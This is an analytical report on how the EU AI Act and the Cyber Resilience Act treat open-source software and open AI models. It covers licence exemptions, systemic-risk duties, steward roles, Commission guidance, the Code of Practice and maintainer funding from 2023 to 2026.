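In a joint paper later that month, the three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology itself. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models through codes of conduct. Developers would have to publish model cards, which are standard descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, but would face no sanctions at first. France and Germany feared that strict rules would hold back Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, two start-ups that hoped to compete with American companies. Parliament's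 negotiators insisted on binding duties, partly because a small company that builds on a model cannot correct faults that only the model's developer can see.

The governments' argument resembled the one Engler made in 2022, but the open-source campaigners had since moved away from it. Unlike the three governments, the campaigners accepted binding duties for every foundation model on the market.

The compromise agreed on 9 December 2023 kept binding duties in two tiers, with fines, and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers of such models would have to supply documentation and respect copyright law. The heavier duties applied only to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models. The agreement also kept a weaker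 form of self-regulation, a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show compliance.

Open Future had proposed two sets of requirements in May and the coalition had done so in July, but that does not show that negotiators took the idea from them. The campaigners wanted commercial deployment, as well as a threshold, to trigger the heavier duties, whereas under the final law those duties depend on a model's training compute regardless of its business purpose.

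### The adopted exemptions

The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the law entered into force on 1 August. Four of its articles ease the rules for open-source developers.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under Article 5 or 50. Article 5 prohibits practices such as social scoring. Article 50 sets transparency duties, including telling people that they are talking to a machine and marking AI-generated content.

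Most of the software still exempt, such as spam filters, had no duties anyway. Osborne (2025) concluded in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, that the exemption was irrelevant to such systems. The French consultancy inno3 called it "purely formal" in *Open Source and AI*. Open Future had made a similar criticism of Parliament's draft. These criticisms were almost entirely right. The main duty the exemption lifted in the 2024 text was Article 4's general requirement that providers make sure their staff understood AI, which means little to a volunteer without staff.

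Article 25(4) requires companies that build high-risk AI systems and the suppliers of their components to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give. People who publish tools, services, processes or components under an open licence are exempt, except when they publish general-purpose models. The maintainer of a free data-cleaning library, for example, need not sign such an agreement. Recital 89 encourages these developers to publish model cards and data sheets.

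Article 53(2) gives the most practical relief. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for the authorities and supply information to companies that build on the model. Providers of open models are exempt from both duties if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish its parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. They therefore do not have to disclose other material that the documentation would have contained, such as how they trained the model and how it performed in tests.

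Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before they release a general-purpose model. Article 54(6) exempts providers of open models that meet the same conditions. This helps an American non-profit such as EleutherAI but makes no difference to LAION, which is based in Germany.

The exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not cover open models with systemic risk. Providers of other open models must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect authors who have reserved their works from data mining, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to Recital 104, these duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

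Open Future, one of the campaigners, had called for transparency about all training data, and the final law came close to requiring this. Parliament's draft had required a summary only of copyrighted material used for generative AI. The final rule covers all the content used to train a general-purpose model, though it requires only a summary. EleutherAI, which had already documented its 800-gigabyte training collection in detail, could probably write such a summary without much trouble.

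Recital 103 narrows all of these exemptions by excluding components that developers monetise. Selling technical support counts as monetisation and, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the recital has no exception for prices that only cover costs. A charity could therefore sell support at cost for a free program without becoming a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, but lose its AI Act exemption by doing the same for a free model.

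Suppose a research group in Tartu trains a small general-purpose model in Estonian, publishes everything Article 53(2) requires under the Apache licence, and earns nothing from it. The group needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but no technical documentation. A start-up then uses the model to rank job applicants and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 53(2), the group owes the start-up no information. But the start-up could argue that Article 25(4), whose open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models, requires the group to sign an agreement to provide it. The group could reply that it only published a file and never supplied the start-up with anything. The AI Act does not settle this, and it has no steward role under which a foundation might handle such requests.

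### What became of the five recommendations

| The campaigners' request | Parliament's text, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of "AI component" | None | None in the articles; recital 103 lists software, data, models, tools, services and processes |
| No duties for publishing in open repositories | Recital 12b: publication is not a placing on the market, but Article 28b includes open models | Recital 103: publication is not in itself monetisation |
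| An AI Office that works with open-source developers | An independent EU body | An office within the Commission; an advisory forum with no reserved seat for open source |
| Limited real-world testing for research | Outside the research exemption | Still outside it, under Article 2(8) |
| Proportionate duties for foundation models | One set of duties for all | Two tiers, with partial relief for open models in the lower one |

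The campaigners got less on repositories than Parliament had offered. Under recital 97, a provider can place a general-purpose model on the market by offering it as a direct download, so a volunteer group can become a provider by uploading one. Recital 103 only ensures that the group does not lose its exemptions because of the upload itself.

The coalition got more than it had asked for on foundation models. It had been willing to accept risk assessment, data governance and technical documentation requirements for every model on the market, but the final law imposes none of these on providers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold.

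Accounts differ on when the exemption for AI systems first appeared. inno3 places it in the earliest versions of the law. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, dates it to the agreement of December 2023 and suggests that this late arrival explains the poor drafting. The Commission's proposal had no such exemption, but Parliament's draft of March 2023 did, so legislators had at least nine months before the agreement to define their terms.

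### Restricted models with an open label

The articles of the AI Act do not define a free and open-source licence. Recital 102 describes one that lets users "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" software, data and models. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that this leaves the Commission some flexibility in interpreting the term.

Kazeeva argues that the vague wording encourages companies to create "openish" systems, and finds the recital confusing. The recital first links openness to publishing the weights and other information, then adds that a licence is "also" free and open-source when it lets people use, change and share a model, provided they credit the provider and keep the same terms. Kazeeva considers whether meeting either condition might be enough. The better reading is that the second sentence merely allows licences to require credit and identical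 terms, as many ordinary open-source licences do. In any case, Article 53(2), which is binding unlike the recital, requires both an open licence and publication of the information.

More seriously, the law does not say whether a licence may forbid certain uses. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source in July 2023, although its licence prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The Open Source Initiative rejected the label because its definition of open source bars such restrictions, and inno3 gives Llama as an example of "open washing".

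A ban on licence restrictions would also have affected BLOOM, a multilingual model that the campaigners' policy paper praised. More than 1,200 researchers helped to create it using a French public supercomputer. Its "responsible AI" licence prohibits a list of harmful uses, so it is not open source either under the Open Source Initiative's rules. The Commission addressed such licences in guidelines in 2025.

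Critics also object that Article 53(2) requires neither the training code nor detailed information about the data. The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after the Act had entered into force. It requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some open-source developers considered even this too weak because it does not require the data themselves. The Initiative replied that privacy and copyright law often prevent developers from sharing data, and that a stricter rule would exclude open AI from fields such as health care.

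By this standard, many models that qualify under the AI Act are only open-weight: people can download and adapt them but cannot reconstruct how their makers produced them. The label's legal benefit is fairly small, however. It saves a provider from preparing two sets of documents and perhaps from paying for a representative, and the developers of the largest models gain nothing. Companies were already calling restricted models open before the Act existed, so the good reputation of open source probably encouraged the practice more than the Act's loose wording did.

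### Why the most powerful open models get no exemption

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Under recital 104, an open licence and published weights are not sufficient reason to excuse their providers from these duties.

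The safety argument is that developers cannot recall published weights and users can easily remove the safeguards. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a submission from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes this argument and adds that thousands of such altered models are already in circulation. In a 2023 study that Kazeeva discusses, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and repair flaws. They expected the balance to shift towards people who want to cause harm as models become more capable.

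The campaigners' main answer was that openness allows outsiders to find faults. Their best example was Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into flattering portraits but produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, a model trained on a public LAION collection, so a journalist could search the collection and find pictures that encouraged this behaviour. Outsiders could not do this with a closed model. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) likewise argues that closed systems hide mistakes and make security depend on trust in a brand.

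This is a good argument against secrecy, but it does not answer the concern about deliberate misuse. According to Kazeeva, the US cybersecurity agency CISA drew this distinction in 2024. Open training data help people find unintended faults. Someone who wants a model to help with a cyberattack does not see that help as a fault, and can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. CISA still found the history of open security tools encouraging, because attackers often obtain such tools even if nobody publishes them. That reasoning is weaker for models that only a few companies can afford to train.

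Creative Commons conceded that open AI can make harmful uses accessible to more people, and the coalition had proposed extra duties above a threshold. Its members therefore had little reason to oppose the systemic-risk rule in principle. The remaining criticism concerned where to set the threshold. Jenia Jitsev, a co-founder of LAION, argued that greater capability does not mean greater harm and that no measure of capability provides a scientific basis for regulation.

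Training compute is a crude measure, but the campaigners' own models fell well below the threshold for the heavier duties. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (text fragments) in its training data, and then by six. For BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters and about 366 billion tokens, this gives roughly 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4 percent of the threshold.

Larger open-weight models soon passed the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, days before the Act entered into force, and reported that training the largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Providers of such models can test them thoroughly before release and report incidents afterwards, but if the tests missed a danger, they cannot correct the copies that others have already downloaded.

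## Putting the steward role into practice, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act gave open-source foundations a role of their own, that of steward. Its few provisions on stewards do not specify what a security policy should contain or whether a company that sells software can also be a steward. Foundations that had opposed the draft act in 2023 spent the next three years helping to fill in such details.

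### The foundations start writing specifications

In April 2024, four months after Parliament and the Council reached their deal, seven foundations announced that they would write common specifications for secure software development. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *The Open Source Community is Building Cybersecurity Processes for CRA Compliance*, its partners were the Apache, Blender, OpenSSL, PHP, Python and Rust foundations, and the work would start from practices that open-source projects already followed. They began early because manufacturers must check the free components they use, and without a shared description of good practice, each company might send maintainers its own questionnaire.

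The Eclipse Foundation launched the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group in September 2024 with the announcement *Securing the Future of Open Source*. By August 2025, Microsoft and Red Hat had become strategic members, GitHub and Google had also joined, and the group's first major document was ready for public review (Harris, 2025, *Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group Welcomes New Members and Provides First Resources*). These companies publish a lot of open-source software and sell products that contain it, so they have a stake in the duties of both stewards and manufacturers.

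Much of the group's work is explaining the law. In its FAQ, it advises that sponsorship payments alone do not turn a project into a manufacturer or steward, according to an Eclipse Foundation blog post. It also advises that installing or configuring existing software for a client is a service and does not place a product on the market. But under the Commission's own FAQ, a firm that writes new software for a client and delivers it under the firm's own name is the manufacturer, and if only the client receives the source code, the firm cannot use the special rules for open source.

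Heise reported that the group's 25-page white paper on stewards concerns a minority of projects, because most have neither a company nor a foundation behind them. The white paper lists unanswered questions, including which national market surveillance authority is responsible in complex cases. A foundation whose projects have users in all 27 member states would want to know which authority's requests it has to answer.

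OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Europe ran a parallel programme with a policy working group, a free training course of 60 to 90 minutes and the OSPS Baseline, a set of security practices for open-source projects. The Act does not mention the case where a foundation stops supporting a project. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* advises that the foundation may then cease to be the project's steward and should clearly tell the project and others concerned.

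Work on European standards was harder. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, so the people who write these standards largely decide what companies will ask of their suppliers. Red Hat's Roman Zhukov, who co-chairs the OpenSSF working group, represents his company at the European standards organisations. The Open Source Initiative also took part for two years, and its European staff spent almost all their working time on this. The staff complained of day-long meetings, decisions that required everyone to be present at once, and financial barriers. Open-source projects usually settle questions in writing over several days, so volunteers can contribute after work and from different time zones.

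The Initiative reported that its efforts were starting to produce results but said it could not repeat them for every new law. It also wanted the standards bodies to let anyone read and implement legally important standards without paying or needing a patent licence. The Commission has promised to fund open-source participants and revise the rules on standardisation, but has not accepted the demand for free access and use.

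### What the 2026 awareness survey measured

In June 2026 Infosecurity Magazine published Muncaster (2026), *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*. A summary attached to the article described 66 percent of open-source practitioners as "unready and unaware", but the survey behind the article did not find this.

For the Linux Foundation report *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, Lawson (2026) asked 843 people how familiar they were with the Cyber Resilience Act, and 66 percent chose "not familiar at all" or "only slightly familiar". That figure includes people who had heard of the act, and it does not measure readiness. Some respondents worked at companies that make commercial products, so the sample does not represent open-source developers alone.

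The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its subscribers, partner communities and social media. This probably makes the result too optimistic for the software industry as a whole, since people reached this way are more likely to have come across the subject. The previous year's figure was 62 percent, from 685 respondents. A four-point gap between samples of this size could arise by chance even if both were random, so the data support Lawson's conclusion that awareness had not improved but do not show that it fell.

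Lawson asked manufacturers separate questions about readiness, and about 200 answered. Forty-one percent expected to comply fully by December 2027, and 39 percent did not know when they would. Only 32 percent produced a software bill of materials for every product, and 51 percent relied passively on the original projects for security fixes. Sixteen percent were helping to develop standards, while 46 percent either did not know about them or were unsure.

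The 28 stewards in the sample were better prepared. Seventeen had a policy for receiving and reporting security problems, although the group is small enough that this is only a rough indication. Among 109 non-commercial developers, 13 percent believed that the act applied to their contributions and 61 percent were unsure. Most non-commercial developers have no duties under the act, and 59 percent of those surveyed said that clear information would reassure them about continuing to contribute. The survey took place early in the year, before the Commission published its guidance.

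### The Commission's guidance on open source

The Commission published draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 3 March 2026, consulted the public and adopted the final version on 27 July. The guidance explains the act through 67 examples, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* begins with who is responsible for a project. Like OpenSSF, it assigns responsibility to whoever publishes the software and controls its releases. A Red Hat employee who can approve changes in a foundation-controlled project is therefore only a contributor. The law firm Orrick confirms that the final version keeps this test.

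The next question is whether the responsible person supplies the software commercially. The March draft contains these examples:

| Arrangement | Placed on the market? |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the software and its updates, and the publisher invites donations | No |
| Only donors receive ready-to-run versions and guaranteed security fixes | Yes |
| The publisher of a free tool also sells optional training and help with installation | No |
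| The publisher sells an edition of an operating system that includes support | Yes |
| A free VPN app lets users pay for additional servers | Yes |
| A manufacturer pays a developer for a feature that everyone then receives | No |
| A non-profit earns money from search engines through its free browser and spends it on its mission | No |

The draft is more generous about donations than the act's recital 15, which treats donations above a project's costs as a sign of commercial activity. Under the draft, a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if the income exceeds those costs. Individuals may also count "reasonable living expenses" as a cost, which resolves the doubt about whether volunteers may pay themselves for their time. Donations count as a price only when donors get something essential that others do not, or when the publisher sets out to make a regular profit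 from them.

The Commission's guidance also goes further than recital 15, which protects a support price that only covers costs. Under the guidance, a publisher may sell optional support at any price if everyone can freely obtain the software and its maintenance, so NLnet Labs could now make a surplus on its support contracts. The Commission relies on recital 18's rule on unmonetised software, but a court might give more weight to recital 15's specific wording on support.

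The draft's most surprising example is a browser that closely resembles Mozilla's Firefox. Under the draft, a non-profit that spends all its earnings on its objectives does not place its open-source software on the market, even if it sells a paid edition, so it can only be a steward. OpenSSF had advised that a foundation becomes a manufacturer as soon as it monetises a program. If the draft's reading is correct, a company that sells a similar browser has a manufacturer's full duties, while its non-profit competitor has only a steward's. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier argument that fairness required covering everyone who makes money from a project. The draft's reading also relies on a sentence in recital 18 that mentions only the development of software by non-profits.

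Under the final guidance, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component should report it through the project's own security channel where one exists, and need not report it if the maintainer already knows about it. Without this exemption, a maintainer could receive the same report from hundreds of companies.

The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had asked the Commission to make clear that merely incidental support does not make an organisation a steward. The final version does not do so, which leaves the status of organisations on the edge of a project uncertain. These include Debian's two legal bodies, which hold its money. The draft mentions collecting donations as one kind of support a steward may give, but a steward must also ensure that the software remains viable, and it is debatable whether keeping a bank account does that.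 Even if the two bodies are stewards, they have no attacks to report, because they neither develop Debian nor run its servers.

The guidance also only partly helps the technician Debian worried about. In its example, someone who installs free software on a customer's own machine without substantially changing it does not place the software on the market. The example does not cover a technician who sells second-hand computers with Debian already installed, and so supplies the system along with the computer.

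### Can one company be both manufacturer and steward?

Many companies publish a free "community" edition of a program and sell another with extra features or support. Under the guidance, such a company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. If the seller is an individual, the act does not cover the free edition, because only a legal person can be a steward.

In September, Fermigier argued on the French site LinuxFr.org that the act's language versions contradict each other here. In English, Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer". He quotes the French as "autre que le fabricant", or "other than the manufacturer". He reads the English text as barring any manufacturer from being a steward, even of an unrelated program, and the French text as barring a company only from holding both roles for the same product. All 24 language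 versions have equal legal force.

The wording does differ, but the English text does not have to mean what Fermigier takes it to mean. Suppose a maker of car parts publishes a free software library, earns nothing from it and maintains it for other companies to use. The company is not the library's manufacturer, because it does not monetise the library. If selling car parts also prevented the company from being the library's steward, nobody would have any duties for the library. Yet the act created stewards precisely for free software that companies build into their products. The draft guidance adds that a manufacturer is by definition someone who places a product on the market, so the exclusion only concerns software that the company itself markets.

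The EU's Court of Justice held in *Bouchereau* (1977) that when language versions differ, courts must interpret a provision according to the law's purpose and general scheme. Under that approach, the French reading should prevail, and a company can be the manufacturer of one program and the steward of another.

Fermigier argues that the Commission has allowed something that neither language version provides for, and his objection is stronger where the two programs are editions of the same software. The Commission avoids the problem by treating the editions as separate products, even when their code is almost identical. According to Orrick, the final guidance treats variants as distinct products if they differ in their components, configuration or available functions. That test works for a paid edition with additional features, but less well for one that differs only in its support contract.

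A court could also decide that a company offers the free edition in order to sell the paid one, and so intends to monetise both. The company would then have a manufacturer's duties for the free edition and could be fined for breaching them. Because the guidance is not legislation, the Commission could change its position without consulting Parliament or the Council. Users of the free edition would often benefit from the company's duties for the paid one anyway, because a fix for the paid edition usually applies to the free one too.

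### Reporting since 11 September 2026

ENISA's reporting platform opened on the day manufacturers' reporting duty began. It has no API through which a company's software could submit reports automatically, so staff have to type each one into a web form. Fermigier counted about twenty fields and noted that the form does not accept attachments. In Bressers's podcast *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (2026), recorded shortly before the platform opened, Thompson put the number of fields at thirty. Thompson, who runs the software company CrabNebula and works on standards at ETSI, one of the European standards organisations, suggested preparing the answers in a separate document in case the site crashed.

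The platform also does not record when a manufacturer became aware that attackers were exploiting a flaw, although the 24-hour deadline runs from then. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has given it reasonable certainty. If an engineer sees an odd log entry at 08:00 and confirms an attack at 15:00, the 24 hours would start at 15:00. If an authority later questions the timing, the company will need its own records to prove when it became aware, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

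The final guidance reduces duplicate reports of flaws in popular components. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report such a flaw only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. In the earlier example of the logging library, the company whose door locks contain the library need not report the flaw after the attack on the heating controllers unless someone exploits it in the locks too, although the company must still deal with the flaw. As a result, the authorities will learn less about which other products are at risk.

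The duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. If a company learns of an attack on an old router that it no longer updates, it must tell the authorities, even though it no longer has to repair the router.

Thompson defended the option of asking authorities to keep a report quiet until a fix exists, because publicity can help other attackers. Bressers replied that once an attack is under way, customers need to know what signs to look for and how to protect themselves, even without a fix. The act partly addresses his concern, since a manufacturer must inform affected users however widely the authorities share its report.

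When reporting began, two measures meant to support the rest of the act were not yet in place. On 13 September Fermigier noted that the EU's Official Journal had not yet published a reference to any harmonised standard for the act, so no manufacturer could claim a presumption of compliance. There was also no programme yet for voluntary security attestations.

The lack of standards affects proprietary software more than open source, because makers of "important" open-source products may do their own assessments without a standard. But they still have to decide what the act's general security requirements mean for their product, and they risk getting it wrong.

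### Who pays the maintainers?

The act requires manufacturers to share their fixes with maintainers, but it does not require them to pay maintainers. Half of the 28 stewards in Lawson's survey named money as one of their projects' greatest needs, and eleven named legal support.

Lawson argues that companies have a financial reason to contribute. Many maintain private forks, which are modified copies of open-source components that they must update whenever the original changes. An earlier Linux Foundation survey found an average of 86 private forks per organisation, costing about $258,000 in labour for each release at $50 an hour. Contributing the changes to the original project would save much of this work, although companies would still have to test the changes when they get them back from the project.

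Lawson also examined 12,863 open-source projects and found that those with contributors from more organisations tended to have better security scores, with a correlation of 0.57. She concludes that a company improves its own compliance by investing in a project. That may be true, but the correlation does not establish it, because companies might prefer to contribute to projects that are already well run, and large projects tend to attract both more companies and more security work. The Linux Foundation depends on companies that pay to support open source, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

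The guidance makes it easier for maintainers to accept money, but it complicates selling the service that companies need most, a guarantee that someone will quickly fix flaws in a small library they rely on. If the maintainer provides guaranteed fixes only to paying customers, the library is on the market and the maintainer becomes a manufacturer. The maintainer can probably still sell a promise to respond quickly, as long as everyone receives the resulting fix. But the customer's competitors then get the same fix for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

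Security attestations could provide another source of income. The Open Source Initiative wants stewards to be able to sell them to manufacturers, who would save on their own checks. But a foundation that sold attestations would need the staff and insurance to take responsibility for them. OpenSSF has also advised stewards against vouching for code on behalf of its users.

In June 2026 the Commission published a plan for public funding and support as part of its Tech Sovereignty package, which aims to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Its *Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) includes an open-source strategy with several measures that affect maintainers and stewards:

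- an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to support the upkeep and security of essential components, and to give Europe the ability to fork projects
- a list of the most exposed open-source dependencies, which ENISA would help to draw up
- faster work on the attestation programmes, along with a voluntary EU framework for assessing open-source software
- a "stewardship toolkit" with advice on legal structures, branding and business models for new foundations
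- a study of whether a single set of EU rules for foundations is feasible

The dependency list would build on manufacturers' bills of materials. The Commission could use it to direct money to open-source components that appear in many products, and might find a small library used in thousands of products before a flaw in it causes an incident like Log4Shell.

The funding is modest for a plan of this breadth. The Commission hopes to mobilise €2 billion over seven years for the whole open-source strategy, including the maintenance instrument, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026). This is two and a half times the €800 million the EU allocated to open source in its current budget period, and comes to about €286 million a year. By the Commission's figures, the EU spends €264 billion a year, mostly on proprietary IT products and services from the United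 States. The Commission did not specify how much of the new money would go to maintainers. "Mobilise" in EU funding plans can also include money from governments and private investors.

The communication has no legal force, and several of its measures depend on new legislation or the next EU budget. The Open Source Initiative welcomed it as an answer to many of its requests. The initiative acknowledged in its text that the Commission did not mention attestations as a source of funding, but credited the Commission with doing so in the accompanying table. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source* particularly welcomed the feasibility study on foundations, which now have to deal with 27 national legal systems. The study does not commit the Commission to do more than examine the problem.

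The Commission also plans a new European steward organisation for open-source software that the EU has developed or funded. The Eclipse Foundation's *Europe Chooses Open Source* supported the maintenance instrument and offered the foundation's help in designing the attestations, but warned against routing European open source through a "single new gateway". As an established foundation, Eclipse could lose projects and funding to a new public body. Its argument still has merit, since the package aims to reduce dependence on single suppliers and one central steward would create another.

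### Do companies donate projects to lighten their duties?

*The CRA's unexpected effect on open source* (Thylmann, 2026), a March post on the blog of the cloud company Giant Swarm, predicted that more companies would give their internal tools to foundations because of the Cyber Resilience Act. It reported that legal and engineering teams were increasingly discussing the idea. It named no company that had done this and gave no figures, so it is evidence that the industry is discussing such donations, but not that they are becoming more common.

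The legal benefit of giving a project to a foundation is also smaller than it might appear. Suppose a company has written a monitoring library, uses it in the machines it sells and publishes it free of charge. Under the March draft of the guidance, the company is already only the steward of the published library. If it gives the library to the Eclipse Foundation, the foundation takes over the steward's light duties, but the company remains responsible for the library inside its machines.

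A company that sells the library as a separate product would gain more from giving it to a foundation. If it also stopped selling the library, it would no longer have a manufacturer's duties for new versions, but it would lose the income. A transfer on paper would not be enough, because responsibility depends on who publishes the software and controls its releases. If the company's managers still decided what went into each version and when it was released, an authority could conclude that the company was still responsible.

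Thylmann accepted that donating a project is no "clean legal escape hatch", but he thought that a company using a library as an outside component is in a meaningfully different position from one that owns it. The difference is mostly practical, since other companies that use the library may help maintain it and the foundation can run one security process for all of them. These advantages existed before the act, but the new duties make them more valuable.

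Donating projects would also move work to the foundations. Each new project that companies use in their products could add to a foundation's duties as a steward, and the donor has no legal obligation to keep paying its engineers to maintain the code. Before accepting a project, a foundation can protect itself by requiring the donor to commit staff or money for several years.

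## Applying the AI Act to open models, 2025 to 2026

Two documents from July 2025 determine most of what the AI Act requires of open-model developers in practice. Independent experts wrote the first, the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers of general-purpose models can use to show compliance with the Act. The second, a set of Commission guidelines, explains which models the rules cover, who counts as their provider and which licences qualify for the open-source exemptions. Early drafts of the Code would have made some developers choose between following it and keeping an open licence.

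### Limits on use in the first drafts

The Open Source Initiative applied in August 2024 to join the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The working group chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment.

Under the draft's transparency rules, signatories had to supply details of an acceptable use policy, a document that sets out what users may and may not do with a model. The AI Act itself only asks providers to describe whatever policies apply. The draft listed what a "valid" policy had to contain, including:

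- the forbidden uses
- how and why the provider monitors use of the model
- when it suspends users or closes their accounts
- an acknowledgement by which companies building on the model agree to comply

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it and close their accounts, but someone who publishes the weights cannot do this for copies that others run. The publisher also cannot attach a binding list of forbidden uses and keep the model open source, because Rule 6 of the Open Source Definition bars licences from discriminating against any field of use.

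The copyright rules caused a similar problem. They encouraged signatories to supply a model to another business only if that business promised to take measures against output that repeatedly copied protected works. An open licence offers everyone the same terms without negotiation, and such a promise would have added a condition on use. The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies from this rule. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, objected for a different reason, arguing that the measures would in effect require filters on AI output, which would threaten users' rights.

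The Open Source Initiative argued in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that companies might avoid open models if they were unsure the models could comply with the law. It added that the restrictions would not work anyway, because downstream users could remove them or ignore the policy.

Article 53(2) exempts most open models from the documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left the exempt models out of its transparency part, so its requirement for an acceptable use policy mattered mainly for open models with systemic risk. The Initiative's claim that open-source projects could not possibly comply was therefore too broad when applied to that requirement. The objection to limits on use was stronger for the copyright part, which applied to every general-purpose model.

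### The third draft and the final wording

The experts published the second draft on 19 December 2024, but it did not resolve the conflict. The Initiative and several other organisations then wrote jointly to the chairs. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made two corrections, which OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025) quotes. Signatories could now answer "none exists" when asked for their acceptable use policy, and the measure that required them to prohibit copyright-infringing uses no longer applied to models under a free and open-source licence.

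The first correction made the policy optional for closed models too, which was more than the Open Source Initiative needed. On the Initiative's forum, a reader said the large makers of closed models would be extremely happy about this. A staff member replied that exempting only open models would have been enough, but that it made little sense to copy restrictions that already exist in law into everyone's licences.

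The final Code of 10 July 2025 narrowed the copyright exemption. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, providers of open models must "alert users to the prohibition of copyright infringing uses" in the model's documentation. Other signatories must put the prohibition in their acceptable use policies. The duty to alert users applies "without prejudice to the free and open-source nature of the license".

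This wording avoids the conflict with rule 6 because a notice about existing law is not a condition of the licence. Someone who uses the model to copy a novel may infringe copyright but keeps the right to use the model. A developer can comply by adding a paragraph to the file that accompanies the weights.

The final Code also requires signatories to take proportionate technical measures to prevent a model from reproducing protected training content, which is harder for open models. The provider of an online chatbot can check each answer before the user sees it. For a downloadable model, a separate filter is of little use because anyone can leave it out, so the provider has to reduce memorisation during training, for example by removing duplicate texts from the data.

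### Hugging Face's remaining objections

In its *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, welcomed the third draft's relief from documentation but considered a copyright policy a disproportionate burden for organisations that release models for open-ended use in many countries. It also complained that the draft no longer made clear when smaller companies were exempt.

Hugging Face's main criticism of the draft concerned the rules for the most powerful models. Providers of these models had to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hugging Face accepted that developers could measure the danger of cyberattacks, but argued that there was no scientific consensus on how to test for the other three. It said a small team relying on open, collaborative research could therefore never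 prove that it had been diligent. The drafters expected the rules to affect only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted this, because small teams were reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on open models.

The final Code kept all four risks. The point about cost is fair, since a large company can pay for evaluations that a small team cannot. But the lack of agreed tests is a reason to develop them, and it affects closed developers too. Governments have also begun to treat the most advanced models as a security matter. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for some weeks on national-security grounds, according to *Europe and Open Source AI*.

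### Which licences qualify

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to pass on the model under the same terms. Providers may verify who downloads a model, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

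- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that start at a certain scale, such as a number of monthly users
- a separate commercial licence for specific uses

The third example disqualifies Llama 2's licence, which has a threshold of 700 million monthly users. Thirty-one members of the European Parliament had asked for such a clarification in an April 2025 letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, which the Open Source Initiative published. They also objected that Meta prohibited using Llama to train other AI systems and that large companies were withholding code and information about training data.

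The Commission met the request on licences but did not make publishing training code or detailed data a condition. Under the guidelines, a provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on its use, including its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means needed to build it into other systems.

The guidelines generally require a licence to permit any use, but they let it restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate, rest on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular users. This is hard to reconcile with another passage, which allows only limits on use that concern attribution and sharing under the same terms. The safety passage is more specific, so it probably prevails.

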